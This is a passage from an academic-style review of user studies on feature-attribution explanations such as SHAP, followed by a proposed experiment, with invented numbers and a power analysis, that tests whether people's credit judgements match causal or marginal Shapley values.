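In one study, 796 Mechanical Turk workers saw explanations of two models that predicted Airbnb prices, and judged which model would be more accurate in practice. One model had learned from listings in New York and the other from listings in Los Angeles. The New York model was the correct answer because it did better on the New York listings used to test both. Each participant made ten comparisons with one kind of explanation: SHAP values, a placebo, or an explanation taken directly from one of two simple linear models, ridge or lasso. All the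 explanations appeared as bar charts in the same format.

| Explanation | 19 numerical features | Eight further features added |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 49.5% correct | 60.2% correct |
| Ridge | 55.1% | 46.7% |
| Lasso | 54.1% | 54.3% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% |

Overall, SHAP users were right 61.6% of the time and placebo users 54.8%. The placebo matters most in the right-hand column, where SHAP users' 69.5% was almost 20 points better than guessing, but people who saw random numbers achieved half of that improvement. Dinu and colleagues suspect that participants without useful information chose the model with the smaller displayed error, although the instructions had told them not to rely on it. That model was the correct answer in six of those ten comparisons.

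Ridge explanations did worse than random numbers in the same column. The ridge and lasso charts explained different models from the SHAP charts, so the study didn't compare explanations alone. In a footnote, the researchers say they measured only whether novices can pick the more accurate of two models from ranked feature importances.

Without a placebo, the 2026 audit could not show how much of the added confidence depended on the charts' content. But all the charts looked alike, so the differences between its variants suggest that the content had some influence.

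### Feeling that one understands

People often think they know how a bicycle works until they have to explain it. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) tested whether Shapley explanations give people the same illusion about a model.

The model used seven features to predict the risk that a borrower would miss a loan payment. Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests. Red cells marked feature values that raised the predicted risk and blue cells marked those that lowered it, with darker shades for larger Shapley values. They could load more requests or enter an invented one to see its prediction. At each stage they rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7.

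| Stage | 107 crowd workers | 40 participants with a moderator |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions only | 4.33 | Stage omitted |
| After exploring the Shapley values | 4.75 | 4.60 |
| After writing down how the model works | 4.61 | 3.95 |
| After a test | 4.63 | 4.10 |
| After seeing the test results | 3.64 | 3.73 |

The crowd workers felt that the explanations had helped, though some of the first increase in their ratings may come from spending more time with the data. Writing an explanation and taking the test didn't change their ratings much, but seeing their results did. In the moderated group, where people spent much longer on each task, ratings fell earlier, when people had to write down how the model worked.

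Six of the test's eight questions were forward simulation, in which participants saw a new loan request and chose which of five ranges the predicted risk would fall in. In the other two, they picked the request with the highest or lowest predicted risk out of three. Guessing would give 1.86 correct answers on average, while the crowd workers averaged 2.66 and the moderated group 2.85. So people had learned something about the model, but much less than their ratings suggested. Chromik and colleagues gave the test only after the explanations, so the scores can't show how much of this knowledge came from the Shapley values.

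Six participants thought aloud while they explored the table. They understood the explanations of individual loans, but their comments suggest that the difficulty lay in working out a general rule from them. All six noticed that the effect of one feature could depend on another, yet they often misjudged how much this mattered. One concluded that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk, but missed that gender also affected the risk.

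These results are a reason for caution about the clarity ratings in the 2026 audit, because participants who call an explanation clear may believe they understand it but do poorly when tested.

### Naming the object and choosing a favourite

Researchers often support a new attribution method with a small user study, but the tasks they choose can measure something other than what they intend. *MorphoSHAP* (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, 2026) introduces a method that treats shapes in an image, such as circles and elongated regions, as the players in the Shapley calculation. In its user study, 43 people compared the method's heat maps with those of Grad-CAM and two other Shapley-based methods, ShapBPT and PartitionSHAP.

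In the first task, participants saw only the part of a photograph that one method had ranked highest, next to that method's heat map. They chose the object's name from four options or answered "not sure". They were right 91.7% of the time with Grad-CAM, 89.7% with MorphoSHAP, 85.6% with ShapBPT and 81.6% with PartitionSHAP. Participants were fastest with MorphoSHAP, but the differences in time were not significant.

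The task measures whether the highlighted region is enough for a person to recognise the object. The researchers call it forward simulation, but participants named the object instead of predicting the model's output. The two answers are the same only when the classifier is right. If it mistakes a bee for a fly, a participant who answers "bee" is marked correct in this task but would be marked wrong in forward simulation.

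In the second task, participants saw the whole photograph with its correct label and all four heat maps, and chose the one or two explanations they found clearest and most accurate. MorphoSHAP received 60.1% of the choices and ShapBPT 24.6%. Grad-CAM received only 15.2%, although its maps had helped participants most in the first task.

Prabhakaran and colleagues conclude that shapes suit human perception better than the alternatives do. The participants' preferences support this as a claim about what people like to look at. But participants couldn't judge whether a map accurately explained the classifier, because they knew only what the photograph showed. They were also instructed to look for maps that highlighted the relevant pixels without being too broad, which favours maps that cover the object, much as annotation scores do.

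### From the model to the world

An explanation can also change what people believe about things outside the model. Tešić and Hahn (2022) studied this in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems’ predictions skew lay users’ causal intuitions*, using a story about Tom, a friend who wants a higher salary. Participants considered nine factors, including an advanced degree, an office plant and a rented penthouse.

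One group of participants heard nothing about AI. A second group learned that an AI system used these factors and had predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000. A third group also received an explanation for each factor, for example that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant. Everyone then rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they expected people with each factor to earn more, and how strongly they would recommend that Tom acquire it to raise his salary. The researchers used the second rating to measure belief in a causal effect.

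In the first experiment, with 93 people, the explanations significantly raised the recommendations, but hearing about the prediction alone did not. Expectations rose when people heard about the AI system, and the explanations had no significant further effect. So the explanations made people more willing to recommend buying a plant or renting a penthouse as a way to earn more, rather than only persuading them that the factors were good predictors.

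A second experiment with 271 people found the same difference between the group that saw explanations and the group that saw only predictions. It also tested a warning that AI systems learn correlations and that their explanations don't show what causes higher salaries. With this warning, recommendations in the explanation group fell to about the level of the prediction-only group.

Tešić and Hahn used statements about what would have changed the prediction. These suggest an action more directly than a list of numbers does, so Shapley values may have a weaker effect. Any effect they do have would cause problems for both marginal and causal values, as an invented example shows.

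Suppose that education raises salaries and that people with high salaries rent penthouses. A model predicts salary only from whether someone rents a penthouse, and for a well-educated tenant it predicts £10,000 more than average. If we knew only the tenant's education, we would expect a prediction £8,000 above average. The prediction then divides as follows.

| Method | Education | Penthouse |
|---|---|---|
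| Marginal | £0 | £10,000 |
| Symmetric causal | £4,000 | £6,000 |
| Asymmetric causal | £8,000 | £2,000 |

The marginal values describe the model correctly, but a reader who takes them as a description of the world will conclude that education is worthless and that renting a penthouse pays £10,000.

Causal values reduce this error by giving education some credit, but they don't remove it. The penthouse still gets £6,000 or £2,000, although renting one doesn't affect anyone's salary. These values don't show whether a feature affects the outcome the model is meant to predict, though the word "causal" could easily suggest that they do.

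Both kinds of Shapley value would therefore need a warning that a feature can affect the model's prediction without affecting the real-world outcome. Causal values would also need a warning that a feature may get a nonzero value even if the model doesn't use it.

### Clear, useful and correct

Ratings of clarity and confidence, and choices of a favourite heat map, measure how an explanation seems to its readers. Having people review fraud cases, pick the better of two models or predict a model's output (forward simulation) tests whether an explanation is useful for that task. Neither kind of measure shows whether the explanation divides credit correctly among the features.

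Forward simulation comes closest, because the right answer depends on the model. But a person can fail it even with an exact Shapley explanation. Under the sickness score from the crowd experiments, a patient with a fever and a cough scores 2, and each symptom gets a credit of 1. Someone who sees these credits might expect a patient with only a cough to score 1, but that patient scores 5. Knowing that removing either symptom raises the score by 3 would be more useful here, although these effects don't add up to the score and so can't serve as a division of credit.

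The most useful variant can also depend on the change people are asked to imagine. For the bike model that uses only temperature, marginal values help people predict what happens if someone enters a different date, while causal values are more relevant if the question is about a different season.

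## An experiment that could compare causal Shapley values with human judgement

Researchers have applied causal Shapley values, extended them and written software for them since 2020. However, a search for studies from 2021 to 2026 found none that tested causal, asymmetric or other graph-based Shapley values with human subjects, though it may have missed one.

Papers on similar methods have offered other evidence. *Shapley Flow* (2020), which gives credit to the links in a causal graph, compares explanations of individual predictions from census data. In one, age looks unimportant under the older methods because it has opposite effects through different links. *CAGE* (2024) extends the causal approach to a model's overall behaviour and argues that its explanations are "more intuitive" because they respect the causal relations among the features.

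*Causal SHAP* (2025) reports a test that adds features in order of importance. On data about irritable bowel syndrome, its method scores 0.859 and a standard version of SHAP scores 0.855, with standard deviations above 0.02. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) measures errors against a benchmark on synthetic data. But the benchmark is an asymmetric causal Shapley calculation on a modified graph, so a low error only shows agreement with the researchers' idea of a desirable attribution.

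In *A Causal Perspective on Shapley Values*, Bucur (2025) looks back on the method he developed with Heskes. He lists applications to COVID-19, kidney patients and cancer diagnosis, along with several extensions, but no test on people. He still concludes that causal information makes attributions "more causally intuitive".

### The nearest existing study

*Outcome-Explorer* (2021) presents an interactive diagram of a causal model and compares it with SHAP charts. Eighteen people without machine-learning expertise used both with data on house prices and diabetes. In the housing task, they had to lower a predicted price from $35,000 to $25,000 with the fewest and smallest possible changes to the house.

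Some features could not affect the prediction because the features they act through had fixed values. Participants changed these features 5.68 times on average with SHAP and 3.00 times with the diagram. The SHAP charts gave them zero importance, but participants tried them anyway. One of their guesses was that the features might affect the outcome indirectly.

People still thought about indirect effects when a chart showed a zero, which is mildly encouraging for Heskes and colleagues. But nobody divided credit, and the guess about indirect effects was wrong for this task. The study also compared a diagram with a chart, and these differ in much more than their causal information. To learn about causal Shapley values, a study would have to compare them with marginal values in the same format, or ask people for their own numbers.

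### Warm pools with and without hot rock

A direct test needs two situations with the same model and the same data but different causes. The design below is a proposal with invented numbers.

Participants read about pools of water on a distant planet. Half the pools contain a certain mineral. Of those, 90% are warm, compared with 10% of the others. A program predicts that a warm pool will give off 200 litres of gas in a day and a cold pool none. It ignores the mineral. The average prediction is 100 litres, so the prediction for a warm pool with the mineral has 100 extra litres to divide between the warmth and the mineral.

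In the chain version of the story, the mineral heats the water. In the confounder version, hot rock under some pools releases the mineral and heats the water, and the mineral has no effect on the temperature.

As in the bike example, the methods differ only in the average prediction when the mineral alone is known. This average is 100 litres under the marginal rule and 180 under the conditional rule, because 90% of pools with the mineral are warm. Under the causal rule, it is 180 in the chain version and 100 in the confounder version. The mineral gets half of the amount by which this average exceeds 100, or all of it if the mineral always comes first, and the warmth gets the rest of the 100 litres being divided.

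| Method | Credit to the mineral: chain | Credit to the mineral: confounder |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | 0 |
| Conditional | 40 | 40 |
| Causal | 40 | 0 |
| Asymmetric conditional | 80 | 40 |
| Asymmetric causal | 80 | 0 |

Each of the five methods gives a different pair of numbers, so two cases are enough to tell them apart. Marginal and symmetric conditional values predict no change between the versions, while causal values predict a drop of 40. Asymmetric conditional values predict the same drop from a higher starting point, so the analysis has to use the amounts as well as the change.

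One weakness is that participants who split the credit equally without thinking would give the mineral 50, which is close to its causal value of 40 in the chain version. A weaker link between the mineral and warmth would separate these answers. If 70% of pools with the mineral are warm and 30% of pools without it are, that causal value falls to 20 and the asymmetric causal value to 40, but an equal split still gives 50.

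Another useful case is a warm pool without the mineral, which resembles the mild winter day in the bike example. With the strong link, the causal values in the chain version are −40 for the missing mineral and +140 for the warmth. Someone who only divides up the total would have no reason to enter a negative number, so it would be hard to attribute an answer near these values to that strategy. The instructions therefore have to explain that negative numbers are allowed and what they mean.

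Some people may give the mineral nothing simply because the program doesn't use it, so a second program could use both features, adding 100 litres for warmth and 100 for the mineral. For a warm pool with the mineral, there are again 100 extra litres to divide. Marginal and conditional values are 50 for each feature in both versions. Causal values are 70 for the mineral and 30 for warmth in the chain version, and 50 each in the confounder version. For larger programs, the package *shapr* (2025) can calculate asymmetric and causal values once the user specifies the causal order and any confounding.

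### Teaching the program and the causes

Participants can't give an informative answer unless they know how the program works and what causes what. In *Plural Causes*, people learned the rule and the probabilities of a game by playing ten rounds, with draws arranged to reflect the true probabilities, before they judged anyone else's results. In the proposed experiment, participants could inspect 20 pools. Ten would contain the mineral, and nine of those ten would be warm.

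The observational data would look the same in both versions, so participants should also be able to intervene. They could add the mineral to ten randomly chosen pools and see nine end up warm in the chain version but only five in the confounder version.

Three questions would then check their understanding:

- What does the program predict for a cold pool with the mineral? (0 litres)
- Of 100 pools found to contain the mineral, how many are warm? (90)
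- If someone added the mineral to 100 randomly chosen pools, how many would be warm? (90 in the chain version, 50 in the confounder version)

The pool experiment should test whether people understand rather than just ask them, because Chromik and colleagues found that people's ratings of their own understanding can fall sharply once they see their test results. d'Eon and Larson put comprehension questions in their tutorial, and they shuffled the order of the games and the names of the players. The pool experiment should also vary which feature comes first on the screen.

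The third question could lead participants to think that interventions are relevant to credit. To measure this effect, half of them could answer it only after dividing the credit.

Participants should not see any Shapley values before they answer. *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (2022) argues that people impose a causal structure on the features in an explanation, and that this can lead to confirmation bias when the structure overlaps with what they already believe. The risk of bias is also a reason to use pools on another planet instead of bike rentals, because most people have firm opinions about cycling in December and might rely on those instead of the rule they have just learned.

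### Asking about the program or the pool

Suppose the program is right about the planet, so warm pools really give off 200 litres and cold ones none. One group of participants explains why the program predicted 200 litres for this pool, and another explains why the pool gave off 200 litres. The numbers are the same in both groups, so any difference in the answers should come from which question they were asked.

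*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) gives a reason to expect a difference. It recommends marginal values for applicants who want to know why a model made its prediction. For biologists looking for causes in data, it finds that conditional values identify more of the truly relevant features when the model uses only a few of them. People's own answers might not follow this argument about which method suits which purpose.

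The table lists the main possible results for the program that ignores the mineral. "Change" means the mineral gets more credit in the chain version than in the confounder version.

| Question about the program | Question about the pool | What the result would support |
|---|---|---|
| Change | Change | Heskes and colleagues: people include causes in the world even when explaining a prediction |
| No change, credit near 0 | Change | Janzing and colleagues: people separate the program's inputs from the world |
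| No change, credit near 0 | No change, credit near 0 | People credit only the direct cause, whatever the question |
| No change, credit near 40 | No change, credit near 40 | People credit a feature for what it reveals, as conditional values do |

The result in the second row would not favour a single method, because marginal values would match people's explanations of the program and causal values would match their explanations of the pool. A change only in answers about the program would fit none of these theories and would suggest that participants had misread something.

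Each person should answer only one of the two questions. Tešić and Hahn showed that explanations of predictions can change people's beliefs about causes in the world, so answering the first question might influence their answer to the second.

### Answers that need not add up

Requiring answers to add up to a fixed total imposes the efficiency axiom, which could produce false support for causal Shapley values in the pool experiment.

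A participant might credit each feature with what it would do by itself. In the chain version, the mineral alone raises the average prediction from 100 to 180, and warmth alone raises it to 200, so this person would want to answer 80 and 100. If the screen accepts only answers that add up to 100, the person may shrink both numbers in proportion, to about 44 and 56. These are close to the causal Shapley values of 40 and 60, even though the person rejects the axiom that attributions must add up to the total change, on which all Shapley values depend.

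One group should divide exactly 100 litres, while another enters any two numbers after being told that they don't have to add up to 100. If the second group's numbers usually add up to 100 anyway, people accept efficiency for this kind of question. If the sums are often near 180, no Shapley value describes what those people think, even if it fits the first group's answers well.

A third group could rate each feature separately. *Plural Causes* used a scale from 1 to 9 for agreement with sentences like "John won because he drew colored balls", and also asked about several draws together. Ratings like these let people call both features important, as Lagnado and colleagues found they often do with agents who share responsibility. But a rating of 7 doesn't correspond to any number of litres, so ratings can show whether the mineral's credit changes between versions but can't distinguish a credit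 of 40 litres from one of 80.

### Distance, noise and camps

For numerical answers, the simplest score is the distance between people's numbers and a method's. If $a_c$ is the average credit that participants give the mineral in case $c$, $p_c$ is the method's value, and there are $m$ cases, then

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{c=1}^{m}(a_c - p_c)^2}$$

Correlations would be a poor substitute. When the program ignores the mineral, the mineral's asymmetric causal value is always twice its symmetric one, so the two methods have the same correlation with any set of answers.

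Even a perfect theory would not reach a distance of zero, because averages from a limited number of people contain noise. The best score a theory could be expected to achieve given this noise is called the noise ceiling. To estimate it, the researchers split the participants into two random halves, compare the halves' averages across all cases, and repeat this with many different splits.

If answers have standard deviation $\sigma$ and there are $n$ people, the difference between the two halves' averages has variance $4\sigma^2/n$, and the whole sample's average has variance $\sigma^2/n$ around the true average. A perfect theory's predictions should therefore differ from the full average by about half as much as the two halves differ from each other. With 125 people and a standard deviation of 40, the halves would typically differ by about 7 points, and a perfect theory's predictions would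 be off by about 3.6. A method with a distance of 4 would then be about as accurate as the experiment could detect, while a distance of 15 would mean that people consistently do something the method leaves out.

A good score for the average can still be misleading. Suppose that in the chain version half of the participants give the mineral 80 and the other half give it 0. The average is 40, which equals the symmetric causal value, although nobody gave that answer. This is a real risk, because participants in the studies by Lundberg and colleagues and by d'Eon and Larson split into distinct groups that gave different answers.

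Computing the distance separately for each person fixes this. For example, a person might give the mineral 75 in the chain version and 5 in the confounder version when the link is strong, and 35 and 0 when it is weak.

| Rule | Predicted credit to the mineral, in the same order | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric causal | 80, 0, 40, 0 | 4 |
| Causal | 40, 0, 20, 0 | 19 |
| Asymmetric conditional | 80, 40, 40, 20 | 20 |
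| Conditional | 40, 40, 20, 20 | 28 |
| Equal split | 50, 50, 50, 50 | 37 |
| Marginal | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 41 |

This person seems to favour the root cause. The result for the whole sample would then be the share of people whose judgements are closest to each rule, which is more informative than a single best-fitting rule.

The candidate rules should include simple habits such as the equal split, since otherwise people who follow them will be counted as supporters of whichever Shapley value is nearest to their answers. Someone who answers at random will also be closest to some rule, so the researchers need to set a maximum distance in advance, using simulated random answers, and classify anyone beyond it as following none of the rules. They could also classify each person on some of the cases and test the classification on the rest.

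### How many participants

The main test is whether people give the mineral more credit in the chain version than in the confounder version. If everyone judges both versions, the researchers can subtract one answer from the other for each person and test whether the average difference is zero.

Suppose they want to detect an average difference of 10 points, and that the differences have a standard deviation of 40. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, the required number of people is approximately

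$$n = \left(\frac{(1.96 + 0.84) \times 40}{10}\right)^2 \approx 125$$

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The 40 is a guess, which a small pilot study should replace. The target of 10 points is the average change if a quarter of the participants followed the causal rule exactly, changing their answers by the 40 points that causal values predict, and the others didn't change theirs.

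The 125 participants are those left after exclusions. d'Eon and Larson lost about a quarter of their participants, and at that rate one would have to recruit about 167. Both figures are for a single group, with one question and one way of answering.

Comparing groups takes more participants. The experiment needs about 250 people per group, or roughly 670 recruits in total, to detect a change between versions that is 10 points larger for the question about the pool than for the one about the program. Researchers with a limited budget should probably drop the ratings before they drop this comparison.

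Participants who judge both versions may notice what changed and guess what the researchers want. Half of them should see the chain version first and half the confounder version, and the researchers should also analyse the first answers on their own. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) cautions that its user study did not balance the order. All 25 participants answered questions about the new type of model before those about the older one, so practice and fatigue could have affected the comparison.

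### Lay people and experts

Lay people are the right participants for this experiment because it tests a claim Heskes and colleagues made about "natural human understanding". Data scientists may know the Shapley formula or remember what a SHAP chart usually looks like, and could reproduce a method's answer from training. Their agreement with marginal values would therefore be weak evidence that those values are intuitive. People trained in causal inference might likewise favour causal values because of their training.

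A separate study of experts would still be worthwhile, since they are the ones who read attributions at work. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues recorded each participant's familiarity with the subject, machine learning and Shapley values, and adjusted their estimates for all three. The pool experiment should record at least the last two.

However, a study with only a few experts can reliably detect only large differences. *Interpretability-by-Design* reports that its method's advantage also holds among the 13 participants who rated themselves advanced or expert. In the pool experiment, with a standard deviation of 40, 13 participants would give 80% power only for differences of about 31 points or more.

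A later study could test specialists on a topic they know, for example by asking doctors to judge a model of disease risk. Specialists would have their own views about what causes what, so the researchers would have to ask each one for a causal graph and calculate the predictions for that person from it. Otherwise, a doctor who disagrees with the researchers' causal graph would appear to disagree with the attribution method.

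### Blame and wording

The pool scenario involves no people because a broken rule can change which cause participants name, as in a story Güver describes about a collision on a footpath. Many real models use features that invite such reactions, so the effect is worth measuring. In an extra version, a separate group reads that a worker adds the mineral to the pool against the rules. The program, the probabilities and the causal graph stay the same, so the Shapley values do too. If this group gives the mineral more credit than the first group does, the size of the difference shows how far blame could distort a comparison based on loans or criminal records.

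The wording of the question also needs care, since Grinfeld and colleagues found that ratings of responsibility and of causal strength can differ. "How many of the extra 100 litres are due to the mineral?" seems safer than asking what was responsible, which may sound like a request to blame someone. The questions about the program and the pool should be identical except for what participants are asked to explain. A smaller group could answer a version with "caused by" instead of "due to", to test whether the results depend on the phrase.

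After participants answer, the researchers could show them several divisions without naming the methods that produced them, and let them revise their answers. Some people might not think of the causal division themselves but accept it when they see it. Others might accept any division the researchers show them, so one option should consist of random numbers.
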